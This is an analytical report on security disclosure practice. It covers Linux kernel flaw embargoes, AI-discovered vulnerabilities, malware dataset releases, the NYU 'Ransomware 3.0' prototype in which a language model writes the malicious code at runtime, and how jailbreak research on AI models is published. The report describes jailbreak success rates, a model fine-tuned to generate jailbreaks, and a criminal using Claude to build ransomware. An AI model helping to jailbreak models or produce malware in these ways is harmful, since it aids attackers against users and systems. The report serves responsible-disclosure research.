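Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaw affected nearly every distribution since 2017, and a security team called Xint Code found it with a one-hour AI scan, according to The Decoder. According to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, developers added the fix to the kernel on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. A working exploit was online within 24 hours, and attacks had been reported by 30 April. Within days,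 Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers.

The kernel developers had fixed Copy Fail in a tenth of the time that a 90-day limit allows, but four weeks later most distributions were still vulnerable. This delay comes from how the kernel team works. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, wrote in a mailing-list exchange, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), that the team's role ends once a fix reaches the main copy of the code, and that it announces nothing to anyone. He said the team had worked this way almost since it began in 2005. Asked whether the finders had included an exploit in their report, he could not remember, because the team had handled hundreds or thousands of reports since.

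The silence is meant to avoid pointing attackers to the fix, but it also leaves a distribution's staff to notice for themselves which of the kernel's many changes is urgent. Copy Fail was published 28 days after the patch, close to the 30 days that Anthropic now plans to allow, but the delay helped users little because few distributions had an update for them to install.

Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that an attacker could combine to the same effect, became public a week later. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaws, did alert the distributions, but only after the fixes had begun to appear in public.

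| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws privately to the kernel's security team and sends patches to a public developers' list |
| 5 May | Developers add the fix for one of the flaws to a public copy of the code |
| 7 May | Kim sends the details and an exploit to linux-distros, under an embargo until 12 May |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit for the flaw with the public fix |
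| 7 May | Kim publishes everything, with the distributions' agreement |

Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) gives most of these dates. The embargo lasted hours instead of five days. According to Kim's own timeline, which a reader copied into flipped's forum thread *Dirtyfrag*, he and the distributions had agreed in advance that he would publish if anyone else did. But no distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within a day. Administrators could disable the affected parts of the kernel, but iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* points out that this also stopped IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and AFS, a file-sharing system.

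The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to third parties who had independently discovered the same kind of flaw. The outsider, who uses the name SiCk, gave a different account in a message that James (2026) quotes and answers in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*. According to the message, SiCk read the public fix after another researcher remarked that it resembled Copy Fail, then built an exploit from it. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know it existed. iTnews reports that SiCk did not use AI to find the flaw.

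The five-day embargo kept Kim's write-up and exploit secret, but not the flaw itself, because anyone could read the fix. An embargo on a flaw in open-source software can work only if it begins before the fix goes to a public list. That is hard to arrange for the kernel, whose developers review most patches in public.

Patching quickly can also create risk. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes an analysis in which Kim wrote that the 5 May fix had accidentally opened another route to the same kind of attack, which stayed open for about nine days. Others on the list questioned this. If Kim was right, some machines were vulnerable to the new flaw only because their owners had quickly installed the patch for the old one.

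### Many finders of the same flaw

An embargo also fails if somebody else finds the flaw independently, and this now happens often. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, which allow embargoes of up to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he described processes "bursting at the seams" because so many reports were arriving from people using language models (Stanley, 2026). He was tempted to assume that anyone could find such flaws and to stop handling them in secret. In the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) listed others who seemed to agree, including maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that look up internet addresses.

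In the current kernel documentation, Linux developers instruct anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because in the security team's experience other people find the same bugs.

Few figures exist on how often different people find the same flaw. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Kroah-Hartman said that different groups report the same kernel bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no number.

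These counts include only people who reported what they found, and nobody knows how many others did not. They also come from popular software, where many people search the same code with similar tools. A flaw that took a restricted model or unusual expertise to find may stay secret for longer. For other flaws, the share of attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway (*k* in the earlier illustration) is rising, which weakens the case for a long embargo.

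Stanley also thought people should avoid using language models to write patches or descriptions for embargoed flaws. According to iTnews, the developer Greg Dahlman answered that such embargoes last at most 14 days, while companies take far longer to train a new model. A model is therefore unlikely to reveal embargoed details that someone typed into it. But another person can ask a similar question about the same code and get a similar answer.

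### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The dashboard also lists a hash commitment for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the details against it. On 2 November 2026 the counts were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
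| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The models' findings are mostly sound, since the firms confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. But the firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without it, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings, and some of those reports may be false alarms.

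Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That figure may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without saying so, and many reports were probably recent. It also counts all released patches, whether or not users have installed them.

In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average leaves out the slowest cases because they were still unpatched. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

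Anthropic also let its own deadline slip. In November it still had not published serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, though they were past the limit in its policy. It gave those maintainers 30 more days. Waiting was probably better for users than publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws. But a deadline is meant to put pressure on maintainers, and it puts little pressure on them if the finder doesn't enforce it.

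Shorter deadlines don't add maintainers, but some of the companies that find these flaws now offer help. In June the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects with one standard disclosure process. Anthropic also runs OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings straight to maintainers who sign up. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and Anthropic has not said which deadline those follow, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. That could be a large gap, since well over half of the reports Anthropic had sent by November went out without the outside firms' check.

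### Who may share findings from Project Glasswing

In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. The original terms required them to keep findings inside the programme, so a bank that learned of a weakness could not freely warn another bank.

According to Quartz, the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. Critics answered that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Financial regulators had been pressing for wider sharing in private, according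 to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026. Partners may now say they belong to the programme, and may share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers or the public. They still have to follow normal disclosure rules, which means allowing time for a patch and leaving out details that attackers could use. The change brings the programme closer to the advice of CISA and its partner agencies against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

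The new terms permit sharing but do not require it, so a partner that finds a flaw in a component that thousands of smaller firms also use can still tell none of them. The old terms show how an embargo can be too broad. An embargo keeps a flaw secret to give the people who can fix it time to do so, and a rule that prevents a partner from telling an affected maintainer works against that purpose.

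### Is the 90-day rule dead?

Anand argues that the four assumptions behind the 90-day embargo have all failed. In The Decoder's summary, these were that the finder is probably alone, any other finder will be slow, the vendor has a head start on the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. On this view, the embargo gives everyone who has found the flaw and not reported it three months to use it. He wants vendors to treat critical bugs as emergencies as soon as a report arrives, and finders to push for much shorter deadlines.

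There is fairly good evidence that the first two assumptions fail, at least for flaws that public AI tools can find. The evidence on patches is also strong, but it counts against waiting after a patch rather than against the 90 days before one. Anand's Linux examples are weaker support, because a 30-day limit would not have changed either of them. Developers fixed Copy Fail in nine days, and the delay came afterwards, in getting the fix to distributions. Dirty Frag's embargo was for five days and broke because the fix was already public.

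Defenders of embargoes mostly accept that 90 days is too long but see problems with having no delay at all. Dahlman (2026) wrote that language models have made flaws much easier to find but not equally easier to fix. He argued that dropping an embargo would not get a fix finished sooner and would slow developers down by making them switch between emergencies. Bagnall argued that if attackers can turn a patch into an exploit quickly, it matters more that everyone releases the patch at the same moment, which requires secrecy beforehand. He also noted that some programs update themselves overnight while others need engineers to plan each upgrade, so one rule may not suit every project.

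Google's vendors raised similar objections when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. A strict deadline might also lead them to fix the flaws Google reported ahead of worse ones reported by others. Vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, which is why Google is lowering its limit over 14 months.

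The dispute is partly about different kinds of software. A large company with paid engineers and automatic updates can often patch within 30 days, and a shorter limit should make it do so more often, as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found for publication in general. A volunteer with hundreds of open reports may be unable to respond to any deadline. Publishing flaws in such projects after 30 days would often mean publishing them without a patch, which did the most harm in the earlier illustration.

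Rising rediscovery makes that outcome less bad, since more attackers would have had the flaw anyway, but does not make the outcome good. In the illustration, if defenders can protect only 10 per cent of systems, publication reduces harm only when more than 90 per cent of the attackers already have the flaw. Samba's estimate that a third of its bugs are reported twice is not evidence of a share anywhere near that high.

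Finders can reduce the risk of a short deadline by supplying a tested patch with the report and by warning distributors before the fix is public. They can also publish in stages, first telling users that a flaw exists and how to protect themselves, then releasing the exploit later. Anthropic's policy already separates its first disclosure from the full technical details, while Google's new rule releases everything on the same date. By early 2027 Anthropic should be publishing the serious flaws that maintainers have left unpatched past the old limit, which will give some evidence of whether its deadlines still get maintainers to patch.

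## Releasing malware code and samples

Advance notice gives a vendor time to patch a software flaw, but malware can't be patched because it already works as its author intended. Before publishing malware, a researcher can therefore usefully notify only antivirus companies, which can make their products recognise the sample. This protects their customers until somebody alters the file. Any further protection has to come from the form in which the researcher releases it.

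Researchers need malware in bulk because machine-learning detectors learn from large collections of harmful and harmless files. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) reports that commercial detectors train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, while academics have often had to use very small or private collections. Two teams that use different private collections can't tell whose detector is better.

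### Five forms of release

The table lists forms of release from least to most restrictive. A hash is a short code computed from a file and used to identify it.

| Form | Research it allows | How someone could get back to working malware |
|---|---|---|
| Live samples | Any, including running the malware on an isolated machine and watching it | The files already work |
| Disarmed samples | Reading the code and finding new ways to measure it | Repair the file, or find the original |
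| Extracted features | Training and comparing detectors that use the same measurements | Find the original, if the release includes hashes |
| Hashes and metadata | Reassembling the same collection, and blocking known files | Look up the hash in a collection of live samples |
| Written description | Understanding the malware and planning defences | Write the program again |

Live samples are easy to find. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that VirusShare, a public repository, held 41,680,896 files. VirusShare admits people by invitation "for safety reasons" and can revoke an account, but it can't retrieve files already downloaded. Silas Cutler, who runs another sharing project, recalled in a talk published by SentinelOne that people had warned him he would be sued, swamped with removal requests and "essentially helping the attackers". He received one removal request in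 ten years, though that doesn't show whether attackers used his collection.

Researchers usually disarm a Windows program by changing its header, the part of the file that Windows reads to start it. For SOREL-20M, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs set two header fields to zero in nearly 10 million malware files and left the rest intact. Other researchers can still read the code and measure it in new ways, but they can't watch it run. Sophos AI wrote in *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* that getting the samples to run again would take "knowledge, skill, and time". It also wrote that the change was meant to prevent accidental execution. That is the more realistic claim, because the change protects a student who double-clicks on a file but is only a small obstacle to someone who knows the file format.

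Features are measurements of a file, such as its size, the system functions it calls and how often each byte value occurs. Nobody can rebuild a program from its byte counts, because they don't record the order of the bytes. But researchers who receive only features are limited to the measurements someone else chose. Harang and Rudd also point out that these researchers can't use features to produce a working file that evades a detector, which hinders some attackers as well as some researchers. Features can also describe behaviour. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) provides reports of what 48,976 malware samples from ten families did when they ran, so researchers can study them without handling a live file.

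A hash can't be turned back into a file, but it can be used to look up the file in a malware repository. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of malware detectors, aimed to replicate earlier work whose raw samples had not been published. It used the hashes from that work to obtain the live malware from VirusShare.

This look-up undermines the forms of release in the middle of the table. SOREL-20M lists each disarmed file under the hash of the original, so an attacker with an account at a live repository can download the original instead of repairing the disarmed copy. Publishing the hashes also helps antivirus companies recognise the files. But when a release includes hashes, the repositories' operators decide who gets the working malware.

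### What the main collections released

EMBER, published in 2018, was the first standard collection for malware detection and contained only features. It was meant to give the field a shared benchmark like those that had helped image recognition research. SOREL-20M followed in 2020 and included disarmed malware files. MOTIF, a much smaller collection, offers disarmed samples whose family names come from published threat reports, so researchers can check how well a detector distinguishes malware families.

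EMBER2024, made with the original EMBER authors, returned to releasing features and covers more file types. Joyce and colleagues write that they cannot release the original files, but they supply code that downloads them from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The code requires a VirusTotal API key. In effect, the dataset combines public features with managed access to the malware.

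For *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected the source code of 6,032 Windows malware specimens from GitHub, rather than compiled programs. They reviewed the specimens by hand and promised a "disarmed" release.

| Collection | Size | Form of the malware | Form of the harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 1.1 million files | Features | Features |
| SOREL-20M | Nearly 20 million files, of which 9,919,251 are malware | Disarmed samples and features | Features |
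| MOTIF | 3,095 files from 454 families | Disarmed samples | None |
| EMBER2024 | 3,238,315 files | Features and hashes | Features and hashes |
| MASCOT | 6,032 specimens | Source code, with disarming promised | None |

Harang and Rudd released malware files in SOREL-20M but left out the harmless files because of intellectual property concerns. EMBER still withholds its harmless files, citing legal restrictions, although teachers ask for them. *BODMAS Malware Dataset* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021) also withholds them, citing copyright, and handles its malware files separately from its public features "to avoid misuse". Copyright therefore limits research, as does caution about misuse. A researcher who invents a new measurement can try it on SOREL-20M's malware, but not on the harmless files that a detector must learn not to flag.

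Sophos AI argued that its files would be of little use to attackers. The malware had been circulating for some time, and most antivirus products would probably recognise it. The servers that once controlled it were probably offline, and attackers could get malware faster elsewhere. In the earlier illustration's terms, *k*, the share of attackers who would have had the material anyway, was close to one. The argument is strong for old malware, and it explains why Sophos AI could disarm the files so lightly.

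The argument is weaker for some of the malware in EMBER2024. Its "challenge set" consists of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The set could be an attention hazard, since it picks out the malware that best evaded detection. But a file qualified only if enough products flagged it as malware in a later scan, at least 30 days after the first. This rule therefore worked like an embargo, although Joyce and colleagues adopted it to get accurate labels.

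Releasing only features did not stop researchers from studying attacks. Joyce and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify a sample of the papers that cite EMBER, and found that 18.1 per cent were offensive research and 36.2 per cent were defensive. One reason is that EMBER came with a trained detector, which gave researchers a common target to attack.

### Malware built to evade detectors

Sophos AI's reasons don't apply to adversarial malware, which is malware altered to get past a detector. An altered file is new even if the malware inside it is old, so antivirus products may not recognise it.

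Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released 77,943 altered malware files, 44,347 labelled by family and 33,596 by type. They took real Windows malware from public repositories and ran it through five automatic generators designed to alter a file without changing what it does. For each original, they kept the version that best evaded EMBER's 2018 detector. Of the originals the detector had caught, 98 per cent in the family set and 92 per cent in the type set evaded it after alteration.

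The files are probably less dangerous than those rates suggest. The old detector caught only 42 per cent of the first set of files even before anyone altered them. EMBER2024's detector caught 98 per cent, and the generators had little success against it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček tested also performed fairly well, though some of the other products on VirusTotal did not. It is also unclear how many of the altered files still work, because they did not test this and generators sometimes break files.

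Even so, the release was about as open as it could be. The files are available through GitHub, and the paper describes no disarming and has no ethics section. Košťál and Jureček released the files so that defenders could train detectors on evasive malware. In their experiments, adding correctly labelled evasive files to a detector's training data generally made it better at catching others. But when they labelled the evasive files as harmless, making them just 0.5 per cent of the training data raised the share that escaped detection from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent. The detector's ordinary test scores barely changed, so its owner might not have noticed.

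These training experiments used only features that Košťál and Jureček had extracted from the evasive files, so releasing just the features would have let other teams repeat the experiments. People who build detectors that read a file's raw bytes, or who want to try new measurements, would have needed the files themselves, which the pair could have offered on request. *WinAPI-AdvMal*, another collection for research on evasive malware, is a more cautious release. It is a table of the Windows functions that 3,799 programs call, 678 of them malware, with the file names anonymised "for ethical purposes".

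MalwareTotal, one of the five generators, raises a different problem. Its developers have not made the source code public, but they gave Košťál and Jureček access on request. They report that it evaded two commercial antivirus products more than 90 per cent of the time, while a generator from a public library managed less than 20 per cent. Košťál and Jureček adapted MalwareTotal and used it to produce 24,253 of the files they published, or 31 per cent. A file is much less useful to an attacker than the tool that made it, and nothing suggests that the pair broke an agreement. But anyone who shares an attack tool privately should settle beforehand whether the recipient may publish what it produces.

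Pierazzi and colleagues restricted their own tool in a similar way. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), they disguised Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps into it. Excluding apps on which their software crashed, every altered app evaded both the standard detector and a hardened version, and most took less than two minutes to make. The team also installed the altered apps on a simulated phone to check that they still ran. They published the method in detail but kept the code and data in a private repository, and they posted instructions for requesting access on the project's website.

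Withholding the code mainly keeps this method from unskilled attackers, as it would with any published method. Pierazzi and colleagues had also seen the drawback of withholding everything, and complained that an earlier attack on the same detector came without code or enough detail for anyone to re-evaluate it.

### What happens after source code becomes public

Source code is easier to modify than a compiled program because it is written for people to read and change. Criminals have reused public source code many times, though it did not always come from researchers.

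In August 2015, the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published on GitHub, for teaching, a simple ransomware program called Hidden Tear, which encrypts a victim's files. He deliberately weakened the encryption so that victims could recover their files if someone misused the program. Criminals were using modified versions within months, and anyone modifying the code could remove the safeguard by fixing the encryption.

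Mirai and Babuk came from criminals. Mirai takes over devices such as cameras and routers and uses them to flood websites with traffic. One of its authors posted the code on a hacking forum in September 2016, and other people soon built their own versions. The code for Babuk, a ransomware program, leaked in September 2021. By May 2023 the research group SentinelLabs had found ten ransomware families that used it to attack one widely used kind of server software.

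No release policy for researchers would have prevented the Mirai or Babuk cases. Researchers can decide only whether to copy and share such code after attackers already have it. The discouraging case of Hidden Tear better shows what happens when someone publishes working malware for education.

Counts of derived families are also less reliable than they look, because counting named families misses descendants that nobody has recognised. When Li and colleagues ran 1,161 programs from their collection through VirusTotal, they could extract a family name for only 9.6 per cent. VirusTotal failed to detect another 9.9 per cent, although the programs' own documentation described them as malware.

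Li and colleagues traced the descent of malware code directly by splitting each program into functions and comparing their structure, which finds copies even if someone has renamed the variables. Functions from XOR-USB, a program from 2009, were reused in malware from 2010, 2016 and 2021. Another line of descent linked 13 specimens from 1997 to 2025. Copying also passed on mistakes. Of the 20 specimens that reused the most code from the Mydoom worm, 13 contained a programming error that appeared in only 7.1 per cent of the collection's C and C++ programs.

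The method sometimes identifies similar code as copied, and a collection drawn only from GitHub provides little evidence of what criminals trade in private. The family trees also can't show how many attacks would have happened without published code, because criminals who find none to copy may write or buy their own. But they show that published malware can stay useful for decades, far longer than any embargo lasts.

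Public source code is not always ready to use. Of the 1,632 C and C++ specimens that came without a compiled program, Li and colleagues compiled 766 (47 per cent) with suggestions from GPT-4o. It is unclear how they plan to disarm the rest of the collection. Source code has no header to blank out, so they would have to remove or break some of the code that other researchers want to study. The originals came from public GitHub pages and may stay there as long as GitHub's rules allow.

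*MASCOT-Android* (2026) adds 1,093 samples of Android malware and an automated system for finding more, which was right about 96 per cent of the time in tests. The paper also reports signs that attackers write malware with language models and that others then copy the code.

### The Ransomware 3.0 case

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes ransomware that a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built with almost no malicious code in it. The program contains instructions in ordinary English. When it runs, it sends them to a language model, which writes the malicious code. The model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. The code differed on every run, which makes it harder for antivirus products to recognise.

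The team tested the program in isolated environments set up as a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The program used freely available OpenAI models and no jailbreaks. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at a commercial model's prices. The prototype could not spread, hide from security software or survive a restart, so it was well short of a finished criminal tool.

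During testing, someone on the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that it was not clearly marked as academic work. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, found it there and announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* dates the announcement to 26 August 2025.

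ESET (2025) listed seven samples for Windows and Linux. It had not seen any of them used in an attack and thought they were a proof of concept or unfinished work. Some coverage left out that caveat, including a Tom's Hardware article that said ESET had reported the program "in the wild". According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET discovered the samples' true origin two days after its announcement. ESET added a note on 3 September saying that the NYU researchers had contacted it, but it still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classed the case as an AI hazard rather than an incident because nobody had been harmed.

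The team had been fairly careful about what it deliberately released. CyberScoop reported that the team withheld scripts, the prompts the program sends to the model, and signals of how the ransomware behaves, for fear that attackers would use them. Withholding the signals also hinders defenders, who need to know what to look for, but the paper does describe some of them. It also prints one of the prompts and refers readers to a listing of encryption code that the model generated. Printing prompts gives away more than a written description of most malware would, because the prompts are the core of this program.

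The paper states that "no usable ransomware samples were released", which is hard to reconcile with the upload. *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* warns that anyone who uploads a file to a site like VirusTotal implicitly gives other people access to it, as ESET's discovery showed. The statement may depend on the word "usable", since iTnews reports that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. But the prototype needed only access to a suitable language model, and the model that ESET identified is free to download.

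A short release check would probably have caught the problem. It would have listed every place the program would be sent, including VirusTotal, and who could open it there. The team could then have scanned the program with antivirus products on its own isolated machines. If the team needed VirusTotal's full range of products, it could have removed the prompts that cause damage, put the university's name and a contact address in the file, and told antivirus companies to expect it. An attacker could delete the name and address, but ESET would have known whom to contact. The check would also have compared the paper's statement with the list of uploads.

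Banning such uploads would be too strict. Li and colleagues uploaded more than a thousand programs to get them labeled, and Košťál and Jureček's software uploads any file that has no recent scan. Uploading can also help defenders, because antivirus companies look for new threats on VirusTotal. The NYU team's mistake was to treat the upload as part of testing without recognizing that it was also a form of publication.

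The attention served the purpose Raz and colleagues describe, which was to raise awareness among researchers and inform defences. ESET's report brought the idea to people who would never have read the paper, and ESET had detection names for all seven samples. The paper suggests other defences for companies, such as planting decoy files and controlling which language models their computers can contact. But the team could have had most of this attention by announcing its own work, and analysts would not have spent time on a threat that did not come from criminals.

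### The dispute over attack tools

Sophos AI defended releasing SOREL-20M partly by citing a consensus in the security industry that "responsible offensive engagements make us all stronger". It named several public attack tools, including Metasploit, which breaks into systems, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. It argued that defenders who can examine and run these tools better understand the threats they face and can prepare for what attackers will do next.

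The consensus is less solid than that, and Mimikatz is evidence for both sides. Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 after Microsoft told him the weakness it exploits was not a flaw. Microsoft later changed Windows' default settings to block the main attack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware used Mimikatz code to spread through company networks around the world.

Releasing an attack tool is easiest to justify when someone could fix the weakness it exploits but has refused to. Mimikatz put pressure on Microsoft, much as a disclosure deadline does. Hidden Tear created no such pressure, because ransomware had existed since 1989 and the program revealed no new weakness. It may have taught some students how ransomware works, but a disarmed sample or a written explanation could have taught them much of the same.

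Crootof objects that closed publication favours large institutions. The objection applies to malware too, because an independent researcher may be unable to afford a commercial supply of samples, as Joyce and colleagues note. It is a good argument for sharing samples and features widely, but a weaker one for sharing a working tool with everyone, because a team can share the tool on request, as Pierazzi and colleagues did.

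Language models are changing the dispute over releasing malware. By the time of ESET's report, a criminal had used Claude to develop and distribute several ransomware variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If attackers can get such code from a model, withholding an ordinary ransomware program delays fewer of them. But defenders can also use models to write test programs, so they have less need for researchers to publish working malware. The case for withholding is now strongest for tools that models can't yet easily reproduce, such as a generator that reliably evades current antivirus products.

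## Publishing attacks on AI models

Companies train most AI models to refuse requests for malware and other dangerous help, and researchers regularly publish jailbreaks that get around those refusals. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak can tell the company before publishing, as with a software flaw. But the company may not have a complete fix, and the same jailbreak may work on its competitors' models.

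### Why software disclosure fits models badly

Disclosure rules for software are designed for flaws in a single program, which its vendor can patch. The same jailbreak, however, often works on models from different companies. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of jailbreak on four models. The most successful kind got harmful answers to 90 per cent of the test requests put to Meta's Llama 2 and 78 per cent of those put to OpenAI's GPT-4. A researcher who warned only OpenAI, and published once OpenAI was ready, would have left Meta exposed. Warning every affected company takes more work and makes a leak more likely. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) adds that language researchers are under pressure to test as many models as they can, while disclosure depends on personal correspondence with each organisation.

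Fixes are also often partial. In the JailbreakBench tests, a widely shared jailbreak succeeded on 90 per cent of requests to one model but on none to GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. GPT-4 was still vulnerable to other prompts. A protective filter cut the strongest method's success rate from 78 to 10 per cent on GPT-4, but only from 90 to 25 per cent on Llama 2. These figures probably overstate the protection, because nobody had adapted the attacks to get past the filter. Retraining a model might be more thorough, but Lent and colleagues note that it can be prohibitively expensive. A finder who agrees to wait for a fix before publishing therefore can't easily tell when to publish.

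How far a fix spreads depends on who holds the weights. If a model runs only on its company's servers, a change reaches every user at once, faster than most software patches do. Disclosure can then work much as it does for software. Lent and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and others, who found a way to extract part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published after the company had reduced the risk.

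Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to fix. The developer can't recall the copies, and someone who wants to misuse a copy has no reason to update it. A software patch, by contrast, usually protects the person who installs it. Reporting a jailbreak can improve the developer's next version and help businesses that offer the current one to customers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs a private copy. That attacker also has less need for jailbreaks, because further training can remove many of the model's refusals.

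Training data causes a similar problem. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of images, its makers took it offline. But companies had already trained models on it, and each had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

### What three studies released

JailbreakBench published its attack prompts, while two studies from 2026 withheld theirs. The larger of the two, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent.

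The other is by one independent researcher. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model hold 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, four of which ended in a jailbreak.

| | JailbreakBench (2024) | ADVERSA (March 2026) | MLCommons (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Published | Withheld, but available to researchers on request | Withheld, but open to authorised reviewers |
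| Code | Testing code published | Testing code and attacking model published | Attack code withheld |
| Results | Every prompt and response | Scores for each conversation | An overall grade for each system; results by hazard or type of attack only for all systems together |
| Advance notice | Prompts and results shared with leading AI companies | None | Notice to developers under a standing policy; early results shared with working group members and outside experts |

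Chao and colleagues published their prompts because many earlier papers could not be reproduced. Some had withheld prompts or code, and others relied on commercial models that kept changing. The team argued that the release was safe because the code for most jailbreaks was already public, search engines could find most of the information the models produced, and developers could train their models on the prompts to make them more resistant. Within two months, other researchers were using the material, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team was using the list of harmful requests from it.

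The argument about public code also applies to the MLCommons benchmark, which uses only known jailbreaks. The comparison with search engines is weaker than it once was, because current models can do work that search engines can't.

Maple and colleagues see training on published prompts as a problem, because a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those prompts and get a better score without making the model any safer. Both teams have a point. Published prompts can help to train a model, but a prompt used in training can no longer test that model fairly. MLCommons's benchmark for ordinary safety divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. A jailbreak benchmark could do the same, with older attacks in the public set.

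The other reason MLCommons withheld material was the risk of misuse. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically do. They do not expect ever to publish individual systems' results on weapons capable of mass harm. They do expect to publish such results on child sexual exploitation later, having heard from child-safety experts that these would help organisations that respond to abuse.

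For now, Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results for individual hazards because the numbers are not accurate enough. Their automated judge makes more errors than they want, and the results for each hazard are based on only 24 original requests. This reason should disappear as the measurements improve, unlike the risk of misuse.

Withholding the prompts also prevents outsiders from explaining why three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before it. The systems may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. Outsiders would need the prompts and responses to tell which, but MLCommons keeps these for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The one review that Maple and colleagues mention came from an MLCommons member, which is weaker evidence than a review by an unconnected group.

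Owiredu-Ashley notified no company because the general approaches that worked were already well documented and the study had found no new technical flaw. But a company that knows about a kind of jailbreak may not know that a particular version works on its current model. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt, and all three judges gave them top scores. Writing to three companies would have taken little effort. The companies might have struggled to reproduce the results, though, since Owiredu-Ashley tried each task only once on each model.

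The attacking model is a more questionable release than the prompts would have been, because a model that writes new jailbreaks is probably more useful to an attacker than the prompts from four old conversations. Ordinary models make poor attackers because they often refuse to write jailbreaks. GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of such requests in early trials. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse far less often, and the paper lists this model among its releases. However, it was not a very good attacker. In long early trials it drifted off its task and started thanking its target for "thoughtful insights".

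The attack tool's training data included the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, so open material from one study helped to build an attack tool for another. Readers can use the tool to repeat the general experiment, but they need the withheld prompts to check the four jailbreaks.

### How often researchers warn companies

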